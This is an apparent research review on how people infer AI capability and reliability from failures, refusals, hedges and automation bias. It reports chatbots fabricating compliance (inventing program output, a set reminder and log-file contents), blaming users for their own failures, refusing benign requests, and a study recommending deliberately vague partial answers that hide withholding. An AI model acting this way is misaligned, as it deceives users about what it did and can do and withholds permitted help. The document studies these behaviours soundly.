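All of the study's percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be due to chance, but the one between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large for that.

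Whether people should rely less on a hedged answer depends on how often such answers are wrong. Suppose a model says "I'm not sure" before answers that are right 60% of the time. A user who only needs an answer that is more likely right than wrong should accept all of them, but people in the study relied on answers with this kind of introduction only 4% of the time. A user checking a medicine dose should reject them all. The same phrase can therefore cause under-reliance in one situation and prevent over-reliance in another. "I'm not sure" was by far the most common expression of doubt that the study collected from chat models. It appeared 2,338 times, compared with 748 for "I'm not entirely sure".

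In principle, a hedge could teach users where a system's error boundary lies, because it marks particular answers as doubtful. This would work only if the model hedged more often on answers it got wrong, and if users remembered which subjects the doubts concerned instead of concluding that the model was unreliable in general. Neither of these results shows whether users make that distinction, because both concern how people respond to hedged answers, not what they expect on later tasks.

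### Partial answers that look complete

Developers can also have a model answer part of a request without saying that it left something out. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared this approach with open refusals. Each of 480 participants evaluated a chatbot's replies to eight requests. The requests were harmless on their face, but participants also read the user's reason for asking. For example, a user might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book or to offend people.

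The chatbot complied fully, refused without a reason, refused with a reason, refused but offered something related, or gave what the researchers call "partial compliance". A partially compliant reply seemed cooperative but was deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that the model was refusing. For example, a person who asked for jokes might have received general remarks about humour.

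Participants preferred full answers, whatever the motive for the request. Among the alternatives, they liked partial compliance best and bare refusals least. Compared with full answers, bare refusals lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again more than twice as much as partial compliance did. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend partial compliance as a way to keep users satisfied without giving them harmful details.

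But this style may also be the most misleading about what a model can do. Users can at least tell from an open refusal that something was withheld. After a vague reply, some may think it is the best the model can do and lower their opinion of its knowledge, while others may not notice that anything is missing and count the reply as a success. The study measured whether people liked the replies, but not whether they reached either conclusion. Participants also saw each kind of refusal only once, so they had little chance to learn to recognise vague replies.

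The term "partial compliance" also means different things in different studies. Li and colleagues count a response as partial compliance only if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for, such as three of five requested jokes. They would probably classify general remarks about humour as non-compliance. The distinction matters for users' beliefs about what the model can do, because three good jokes are evidence that it can write jokes and general remarks are not.

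Zheng and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 and found that they seldom used partial compliance, the response participants preferred, and used other kinds of refusal more often. Reward models, which score responses during training, often ranked partial compliance lowest. People who used the nine models would therefore have seen open refusals more often than vague replies, at least to requests like these.

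### How people explain refusals to themselves

Interviews give some idea of how people explain an assistant's refusals. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used language models for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users.

Some users blamed themselves when the model refused. One felt shame the first time, as though she had brought up something inappropriate, and another came to believe that the model had stopped because he was getting too worked up. A third user called blunt refusals "corporate" and took them as a message from the company. A fourth felt "kind of betrayed" when the model would not help during an online conflict, but later decided that it was "just a machine trying to be safe".

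Others thought the model had misunderstood them. One man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the model replied that it was "not able to give medical advice", which he had not asked for. Another user was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the model told her "I can't break curses for you", and she reacted with "I certainly hope you don't!" The model phrased both replies as statements of inability, but neither user took them as information about what it could do.

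In these accounts, people attributed refusals to themselves, the company, safety measures or a misunderstanding, rather than to a lack of ability. This is some evidence against the idea that users generally mistake a rule against answering for an inability to answer. But several of these people already knew from long personal conversations with a model that it could discuss such subjects. Someone who met a refusal in their first conversation would not know this. The interviews also concerned emotional support, where people may pay more attention to whether the model is on their side than to how capable it is. One professional expected that a person who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

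Users preferred refusals that cited the system's limits to ones that implied the user had done something wrong. One user praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for replying that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This wording may spare people's feelings, but if a rule caused the refusal, it misleads them about what the system can do. They might also expect the system to answer once it had learned more.

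The same user had come to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject. She thought the changes of subject might suit newcomers, but for regular users they were "camouflage" that made it harder to tell what was going on. Her experience suggests that the high ratings Zheng and colleagues found for vague replies in their experiment might not last once people have seen many of them. This is only one person's account, but the experiment could not have detected such a change.

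### Testing whether people mistake a rule for a limit

None of these studies directly tests whether people take a policy refusal as evidence of inability, or an omission as evidence of a limit. A person's expectation of success has two parts:

chance of success = chance that the system answers × chance that its answer is correct

Suppose two people think a system has a 90% chance of answering a request and an 80% chance of being correct if it does, which gives a 72% chance of success. The system then refuses a similar request. One person blames a rule and lowers only the first estimate, to 20%. The other suspects the system is incapable and lowers both estimates to 40%. Both now expect success 16% of the time, although only the second has changed their mind about the system's ability. An experiment would have to ask for the two estimates separately to detect this difference.

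The experiment would also need a system whose ability the researchers knew. They could instruct a model that summarises rental contracts well to refuse to do so. Participants would first estimate how well it could summarise several kinds of document. Four groups would then see it refuse to summarise a rental contract, one with no reason given, one with a claim of inability, one with a statement of uncertainty and one with a rule cited. A fifth group would see a bad summary, and a sixth would see nothing, to show how much estimates change just from answering the same questions twice.

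Participants would then predict how well the model would summarise a rental contract if the researchers removed the instruction, and earn money for accurate predictions. If people understand policy refusals, those who saw the rule should change their estimates about as little as those who saw nothing. If they mistake the rule for a limit on the model's ability, their estimates should fall towards those of the group that saw a claim of inability. The bare-refusal results would show which explanation people assume when the model gives none. Predictions about employment contracts and arithmetic would show how far any loss of confidence extends to other tasks.

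To test omissions, the model could leave the termination clause out of a summary without comment, with a note that a rule prevented it from including the clause, or with a note that it could not interpret the clause. Half of the participants would also see the full contract. The researchers would need to ask participants whether anything was missing before asking why, since people who had not noticed the omission could not have drawn a conclusion from it.

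If participants' estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, such an experiment would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. It would need about 400 in each group to detect a 5-point difference, which is about the size of the effect that Dreyfuss and Raux found between easy and hard failures.

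## Automation bias and the errors users do not notice

A user can learn only from the failures they notice. The strawberry user knew the right answer and saw the mistake at once. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a long contract usually can't spot a mistake, and will count a wrong summary as a success. Most of the experiments described so far avoided this problem by showing participants whether the system was right. Research on automation bias covers what happens when nobody tells the user.

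Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff, gives the example of software that fails to warn of an excessive dose. A reader who overlooks a termination clause because an assistant's summary left it out makes the same kind of error. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice, as when a reader misses a deadline because the summary gave the wrong date.

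### How unnoticed errors distort beliefs

If users judge a system only by the errors they notice, then

apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and its user catches one error in four. Out of 100 answers, the user notices five of the 20 errors and counts the other 15 as successes, so the system appears to be wrong 5% of the time. A second system that is wrong 10% of the time, but always obviously, would appear twice as bad, so a user who tried both would probably choose the first, even though it makes twice as many errors.

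Users who knew what share of errors they noticed could correct their estimate of the system's error rate, but ordinary use shows them only the errors they notice. To learn that share, they would have to check a random sample of answers thoroughly, including the ones that looked fine.

The apparent error rate also affects how much the user checks. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds an error if there is one, and each missed error wastes an hour. Checking saves time if more than one answer in 12, about 8%, is wrong. The user of the first system should check everything, since 20% of its answers are wrong. But they think only 5% are, so they stop checking. If they then notice only one error in ten, the system appears to be wrong 2% of the time, and they have even less reason to start again.

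Checking a reliable system less is therefore not a bias in itself, but it becomes one when the user's estimate of reliability depends on checks they no longer make. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which people become less likely to notice critical information as automation becomes more reliable.

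A more reliable system may leave fewer errors unnoticed even if users notice a smaller share of them. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% and the share noticed falls from 25% to 10%, the number of unnoticed errors per 100 answers drops from 15 to nine. But a user who judges the system by the errors they notice now underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten instead of four. Low reliability does not make people good at finding errors either. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one study detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

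### A first and a second failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how users' trust and checking change after they notice a failure. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they also had to record carbon dioxide levels and respond to an icon at the same time. The students had practised finding faults without the aid and passed a test. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

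All students received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half had seen only correct diagnoses until then, and the other half had also received a wrong one at the start. Within each half, some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final failure and others saw 20.

Trust fell sharply after an early failure and recovered slowly. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first. Students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust returned. A trust questionnaire at the end of the session would therefore have missed much of what they had learned from the failure.

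Seeing the early failure also seems to have made students less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant.

There was little evidence for the other half of the feedback loop, in which success reduces checking. Checking did not fall significantly over the session, and students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five (five students did in the first group and six in the second). Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, especially in people who have just been told to check everything.

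*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment and an earlier one, in which students did check fewer readings over time. But they mainly dropped readings that were useful rather than essential and still checked more than 90% of the essential ones, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness.

The simulation also made failures hard to miss. If a student accepted a wrong diagnosis, the repair failed and the alarm stayed red. A chatbot gives no such signal when it gets a date wrong, so its users may never notice the kind of early failure that made these students careful.

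### Looking without seeing

Users who check an answer can still miss what is wrong with it. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had looked at all the necessary readings, which clearly contradicted the aid. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five could not answer correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

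In the earlier experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed wrong advice had checked everything they needed to. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer on the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it had spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The share of errors a user notices therefore has two parts:

share noticed = share checked × share recognised when checked

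Someone who checks half of an assistant's wrong answers, and recognises half of the ones they check as wrong, will notice a quarter of the errors. Counting clicks, or asking people whether they verify an assistant's answers, measures only how often they check.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concluded that attention plays a central role. It found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not solve this. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and the review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The spacecraft experiment fits this conclusion, since all the students had been told to check and some still followed the wrong diagnosis. But it also suggests that experiencing a failure can help when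 a warning does not.

A user who notices an error still has to correct it, and relying on a system may make this harder. In the earlier experiment, one version of the aid also carried out the repairs. Students who used it worked faster and kept oxygen levels steadier than students with less automated aids. But when they later worked alone, they were no better at stabilising the system than before using the aid, while the other groups had improved.

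### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A trial that ran from June to August 2025 tested whether doctors would follow a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

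Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases when the recommendations were error-free and in 76.1% when they were flawed.

The effect of each wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages imply. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the 14-point average difference corresponds to about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores in the same three cases dropped by about 40 points.

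But this comparison does not show how much of the drop was automation bias. The control group received good advice on all six cases and the other group on only three, so the other group would have scored lower even if it had recognised and ignored every error. A third group with no AI would have shown whether wrong advice made physicians worse than they were on their own. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, provides better evidence of harm. Systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

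In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a model made naturally. They had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that cites passages from medical texts. Physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

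When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right at first kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no cited passage supporting CORA. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept their answer in only 8 of 23. Since CORA was wrong in all these cases, no passage could have proved its answer, although many were probably about the right disease or drug.

The study does not prove that the citations changed physicians' minds. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged the passages more generously. Trusting the citations was also generally sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the rest. But people are most likely to miss an error when a usually reliable cue fails. Physicians never learned whether CORA had been right,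 so they could not discover when a passage that seemed supportive had accompanied a wrong answer.

Professionals do not always follow wrong advice so readily. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The total is low partly because the AI was seldom wrong, but even when it was wrong, only about one reading in ten met this definition. Pathologists examine slides routinely, which may have made these errors easier to spot than a mistake in a written answer.

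These trials mainly concern commission errors, but omissions may be more common in practice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compared AI systems' advice on 100 medical cases with specialists' ratings of what a doctor should and should not do. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the system had only implied it, so the true share may be lower. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a missing test, unlike a wrong diagnosis, gives a physician nothing to compare with the patient's symptoms.

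### What people can tell from the answer alone

Doctors can at least compare advice with their own knowledge, but the participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) mostly could not. The researchers showed 301 online participants questions from trivia quizzes and MMLU, a test of academic subjects, along with a language model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

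The researchers used AUC to measure how well the models' confidence and the participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

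Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the academic questions. The experiment probably exaggerates this, because the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only about half of them correctly. Participants who had learned from everyday use that chatbots are usually right would have been too confident here. The models are also several generations old. But neither the choice of questions nor the age of the models explains why the models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right than participants' judgments were on the same questions.

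In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The explanations in the cooking-video experiment likewise raised students' confidence but not their accuracy.

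Expressions of doubt were more useful, provided they matched the model's own confidence. When the researchers kept only the judgements where the two matched, participants' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these judgements from existing data, so no participant used a system whose expressed doubt always matched its confidence.

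Deferring to the model was a reasonable strategy for these participants. On the academic questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who know less than the system can do better by deferring to it, even if they accept many wrong answers.

People may judge AI answers by qualities other than correctness. In a small study, *Plausibility as Failure* (December 2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators assess answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not work. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist, including a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Gemini correctly replied that there was no such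 charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this list misleading speculation, and none of the evaluators reported it.

This is weak evidence that the evaluators missed an error. A reader could reasonably see the list as a helpful addition, since Gemini had already said that the charter did not exist. The evaluators also belonged to the six-person research team, and the study had no comparison group. The study is more useful as a source of examples than as a measure of how often people overlook mistakes, though its finding about length agrees with the much larger experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

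### Why people both reject and over-trust AI

Algorithm aversion and automation bias seem to be opposites, but people may show both because some errors are easier to see than others. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who watched the algorithm could see how far its forecasts missed. In many studies of automation bias, participants get no sign that the system has made an error. The same person could therefore reject a system after seeing its few mistakes and rely too much on another that makes many hidden ones.

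The spacecraft experiment is the best evidence for this explanation. Everyone had the same aid, but students who had discovered that it could fail trusted it less, checked more and seldom followed its next mistake. The explanation also fits the finding that errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. Outside the laboratory, these are often the errors users can recognise, so an assistant may lose more trust over a miscounted letter than over a misread contract because users notice only the miscount.

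People also reject good advice from systems they have not seen fail, which the visibility of errors does not explain. When physicians in the dermatology study were wrong and CORA was right, they kept their own answer 36% of the time, although nobody had told them about any errors by CORA. Wu and colleagues found something similar in a randomised study of 101 American physicians. Those with access to an AI assistant wrote better treatment plans than those without, but often left out good recommendations the assistant had made. Some may have distrusted AI because of mistakes they had seen elsewhere, and others may have thought that advice about counselling or follow-up did not belong in their answer.

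The two literatures also cover different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster for future rounds, whereas most studies of automation bias show people a recommendation and record whether they follow it. A person might prefer not to use a system but still defer to it when its answer is on the screen, especially if they are busy or have no answer of their own. A direct test would use one system with one error rate, show its errors to only half of the participants, and measure both decisions.

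People can also accept wrong advice and reject correct advice in the same task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants received recommendations about which way to manoeuvre. They followed 75.3% of the correct recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones, so they had noticed some of the errors. Their main difficulty was telling correct advice from wrong advice, rather than trusting the system too much or too little.

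## Conversation logs and interviews with users

Everyday requests to an assistant can reveal what people think it can do, because users choose what to ask, whereas in most experiments researchers choose the tasks. Someone who pastes a web address and asks for a summary probably believes that the assistant can open the page. If it cannot, its reply may correct that belief or strengthen it.

### Requests the assistant could not fulfil

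In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien and colleagues searched for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its code is public, so the researchers knew that it handled only text and could not access the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

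The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code, used language models to find likely cases, and checked these by hand. Removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages left 754. In 450 of these, the user's request assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. The table shows the four most common assumptions. The researchers treated each IP address as one user.

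| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Users who assumed it in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages or other online sources | 221 | 25.3% | 26 of 144 |
| Work out calculations like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 7 of 77 |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 7 of 70 |
| Produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

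A few users assumed that the chatbot remembered earlier conversations (8), had access to their computer (7), knew about the latest software (6) or would obey a command to clear the conversation (5).

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those the researchers started with, but the true share is probably higher because the language models will have missed some cases. In an earlier random sample of 500, the researchers flagged 50, although their categories were broader then. They later dropped categories they could not agree on. For example, a user who asks whether code "works" might expect the chatbot to run it, or might just want an opinion.

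The calculation category is the least convincing of those O'Brien and colleagues kept. They included even "1+1", because a language model without tools predicts the digits of an answer instead of computing them. But a user who asks for 1+1 only needs to believe that the answer will be right, and it almost certainly will be.

### How the chatbot replied

Explicit refusals appeared in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The researchers counted them by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed indirect admissions. They did not count the other four kinds of reply, but the examples they give show that a user could learn little from each.

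Some answers included caveats. When users asked for a program to collect data from a particular website, the chatbot often made up names for the parts of the page and added that these might need adjusting. A careful reader would know from this that the program needed checking, but not that the chatbot had never seen the page.

In other cases, the chatbot steered the user to a different task. One user asked for 56^79 times 9206 and received a Python program. The chatbot said it had no Python interpreter only after the user asked what the program would print. Many users did not want a program and kept asking for the number.

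The chatbot also attempted tasks without mentioning any limitation. On what looked like a homework problem, it calculated the Earth's temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero, when the usual answer is about 255 kelvin. The user went on to the next problem without comment.

The most misleading failure was fabricated compliance, in which the chatbot claimed to have done something it had not. It confirmed that it had set a reminder to call someone, and it listed "key points" from a web page, but the page described a different method. Another user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and displayed its supposed output, two sets of numbers that added up to 389 but included a 6 and a 14 that were not on the list.

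Among the common assumptions, refusals were rarest for web access and calculations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because false results of these kinds are easy to produce in text. A text-only chatbot can invent a summary of a page it has not read, but it can't easily fake a picture, though it did sometimes supply links to pictures that did not exist. They also note that they excluded conversations in which a user asked for a picture, a calculation or a program's output and seemed satisfied with Python code instead. This left a larger share of refusals in those three categories than in the web category. But calculations had a refusal rate of only 25.9% under the same rule, so the rule alone probably does not explain the high rate for pictures.

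The chatbot's refusals were not always reliable. It once declined to collect data from a website, calling this "unethical", when it could not have reached the site anyway. Another user repeatedly asked for the contents of a log file. The chatbot at first correctly replied that it had no access to any such file, but it eventually invented the contents. A user who gets an answer this way has some reason to keep asking after the next refusal.

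Some replies also give the wrong cause for a failure. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a web address. The chatbot guessed the column names, and the program failed because some of those columns did not exist. When the user reported the error, the chatbot told them to make sure the dataset had loaded correctly. A user who believed this would have looked for a fault in their own data and would not have learned that the chatbot could not open the file.

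### Users who ask again

If people learn from failures they can see, they should stop asking for things the chatbot visibly cannot do. The last column of the table fits this prediction. None of the 62 users who asked for images or other non-text output did so in a second conversation, whereas 26 of the 144 who assumed web access assumed it again in a second conversation. These 26 people accounted for nearly half of the conversations in which users assumed web access.

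But users who got a clear refusal may simply have left. Those who asked for non-text output were the least active overall, which fits this explanation. The difference in repeat requests remained after the researchers adjusted for each user's activity, but they could not rule out that the refusal had made people leave. If it did, this would be another example of the hot stove effect.

Programmers may also need documentation more often than pictures. Asking about a link also sometimes worked. For a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers, the chatbot guessed the column names correctly, probably because they were common in its training data. A user who got a working program had little reason to suspect that the chatbot had not opened the link.

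### What a request reveals about a belief

O'Brien and colleagues stress that a request is only indirect evidence of what a user believes the chatbot can do. Some users may have been testing it, and others may have pasted in an assignment without thinking about which parts it could do. At least 79 of the 450 conversations looked like coursework.

What users did after a failure is often evidence of what they inferred about the chatbot's limits. Some pasted in the text of a page after learning that the chatbot could not open it, so they had apparently accepted the limit. Another user asked five times for graphs of share prices and finally suggested that the chatbot could take screenshots of Python's results, so this person evidently still thought it could run code. A third asked "where are you reading those code?" after supplying a link, which suggests they had noticed that the chatbot was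 not using the link.

It is much harder to detect in logs when users underestimate an assistant. Someone who wrongly believes that an assistant cannot open web pages will copy the text in or not ask at all, and neither clearly shows the mistake. This matters more now that many assistants can search the web and run code. Most of the requests in the table would be reasonable to make of such an assistant, and a person who learned the old limits from WildChat's chatbot might now be too cautious.

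### Who or what users blame

Researchers usually have to ask people why they think a system failed. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, mostly Apple's Siri. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. Most remembered giving it between two and six chances at an important task before making up their minds. One said she had given it the benefit of the doubt and then decided "you're always going to be rubbish". After the assistant failed at harder tasks, users often limited it to simple ones such as setting reminders.

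Giving up after a few failures can be sensible. Suppose an assistant that can do a task succeeds 80% of the time, and an assistant that can't do it still gets it right by luck 10% of the time. If a user initially thinks both kinds are equally likely, two failures in a row leave only about a 5% chance that the assistant can do the task. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If both happened because the assistant misheard the same word, the user learns little from the second. Misheard or misunderstood words were the problem participants mentioned most often, and four of the five women said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice.

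Participants who considered themselves less technical expected more of the assistant at first. When it failed, they tended to blame themselves, and some felt stupid. They were also more likely to think the assistant could never learn, and they experimented less. More technical participants tended to blame the technology, but they were more forgiving and kept trying different commands. One knew speech recognition was difficult and so was not annoyed by mistakes. Another had worked out that the assistant relied on keywords, so saying "weather" was enough.

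Jokes seem to have made the problem worse. Nearly all the participants had begun by playing with the assistant, and its developers had written funny replies to certain phrases. One woman was surprised that it could not understand her requests when it had "nailed the jokes". A person who can joke can usually follow a simple request, and she seems to have expected the same of the assistant.

Luger and Sellen interviewed only people who had used an assistant regularly for at least a month. This excluded anyone who had given up after the first few failures, so the interviews may make users seem more patient than they are. Participants also reported the number of failures from memory, sometimes long afterwards.

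In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise writing instructions for a language model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these participants expected the model to understand plain descriptions of what they wanted, and when it failed they blamed the model's limits rather than their prompt. The less technical users of voice assistants did the opposite. The type of task may partly explain the difference, since a person who has spoken to Siri can easily suspect their accent or choice of words, while someone who has written a clear English sentence may see nothing wrong with it.

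Even a user who correctly blames the prompt may fix the wrong part of it. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues) compares two explanations for why beginners struggle to get working code from language models. Students might lack the technical vocabulary, or they might not realise how much information the model needs. The paper favours missing information over wording. A student who blames the wording will swap one term for another when they should be adding details.

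### When taking the blame helps

*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Villareale and Zhu, 2021) analysed the questions and discussions in one session of *Hey Robot*, a board game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a particular word without saying it themselves. For "India", a player might ask where the Taj Mahal is. Players first asked questions that made sense to them. After some failures, for which they blamed themselves, they noticed that the speaker seemed to respond to keywords rather than whole sentences, and they changed their questions to suit it.

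Players who blamed themselves, for example by saying "I could have asked the question differently", tended to learn more about how the speaker worked. Those who blamed the AI kept asking questions that made sense to them. Villareale and Zhu therefore suggest that explanations should encourage users to consider how they contributed to a failure.

That advice might not have helped the voice assistant users who already felt stupid. Whether an explanation gives the user something to try may matter more than whether it blames the person or the machine. "I should have asked differently" and "it listens for keywords" both give the user something to try, unlike "I'm stupid" and "it's rubbish". This would reconcile the two studies, but the evidence is thin. The game researchers described their analysis as preliminary, and players who were already better at the game may have found it easier to think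 of other questions. The game also made people take another turn after a failure, whereas Siri's users could stop.

### Failures that make no sense to people

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports how players explained AI failures whose true cause the researchers knew. The work was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Participants with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II played a small custom version in which they could let an AI help them or play without it. The researchers had programmed the AI to stop attacking in certain situations, which made it fail in about a third of the rounds. For example, it stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

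After a few important failures, several participants called the AI "terrible" and were reluctant to use it. Druce and colleagues suggest that they reacted this way because they were used to commercial games, whose developers make sure the AI nearly always behaves as expected. The reaction may have been reasonable. A player who cannot tell which third of the rounds will go wrong may do better without the AI, depending on how serious a failure is.

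Other participants understood correct explanations of the failures but rejected them. The explanations "made no sense" to them because a human would never fail in that way. Many described the AI's behaviour in human terms, such as "It is scared of the big enemies." These participants openly stated the assumption that an AI fails as a human would, which the experiments on human projection mostly inferred from participants' estimates. The paper does not report how many participants reasoned this way, and the faults were so arbitrary that their scepticism was understandable.

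Participants' mental models improved after a tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning. They became better at deciding when to use the AI, and some learned to draw enemies away from the corner where the AI failed. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Few StarCraft players would think to count their marines, and they have far more to watch than the workers in the assembly-line game, who learned without explanations.

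### What children expect before a failure

People have expectations about AI's limits before they see it fail. For *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) first asked eight children to invent puzzles that would be easy for them and hard for AI. One child designed a puzzle about how to start a relationship. Another wrote a riddle that depended on two meanings of "getting out" in baseball, expecting that AI would not "get the joke". A third thought AI could not draw a circle out of squares because it would try to make the circle perfect.

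These children seem to have stereotyped AI as a machine that is fast and logical but rigid, with no experience of human life. They did not assume that it has trouble with the same things as people. The instructions encouraged this by asking for puzzles on which people and AI would differ. The stereotype might still lead to wrong inferences. A child who expects AI to fail at jokes may learn little when it does, but be very surprised when it miscounts letters.

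The researchers then had 106 children, mostly aged about 9 to 14, solve visual puzzles at a university open day and write down whether and how AI could solve them. Thirty-four thought AI could reason simply because it was AI, or because it was smart or fast. Another 34 thought it followed rules or used knowledge that people had given it, and 38 thought it learned patterns from data. The first view became less common with age and disappeared after sixth grade, when American children are about 12. By seventh grade, learning from data was the most common view.

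Each view suggests a different cause for a failure. A child who thinks AI follows its programmers' rules might blame the programmers, and one who thinks it learns from data might conclude it needs more examples. A child who thinks it is simply smart has no obvious explanation. Dangol and colleagues did not test this, because the children never saw an AI fail. They did find that some children's beliefs were out of date. One of the eight said "AI don't Google", although chatbots could search the web by then. The most common mistake in WildChat was the opposite, as users assumed the chatbot had web access when it did not.

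### Agents and the search for a cause

Failures are even harder to explain when they involve agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as search engines and calendars. If an agent fails to add a meeting to a shared calendar, the model may have misunderstood, the calendar service may be down, the agent may lack permission, or the user may have left out the date. Suppose each problem independently has a 5% chance of occurring. The agent then succeeds about 81% of the time, and the model is at fault in only about a quarter of the failures. A user who blames the model every time will greatly underestimate its ability, and may not realise that granting permission would raise the success rate to about 86%.

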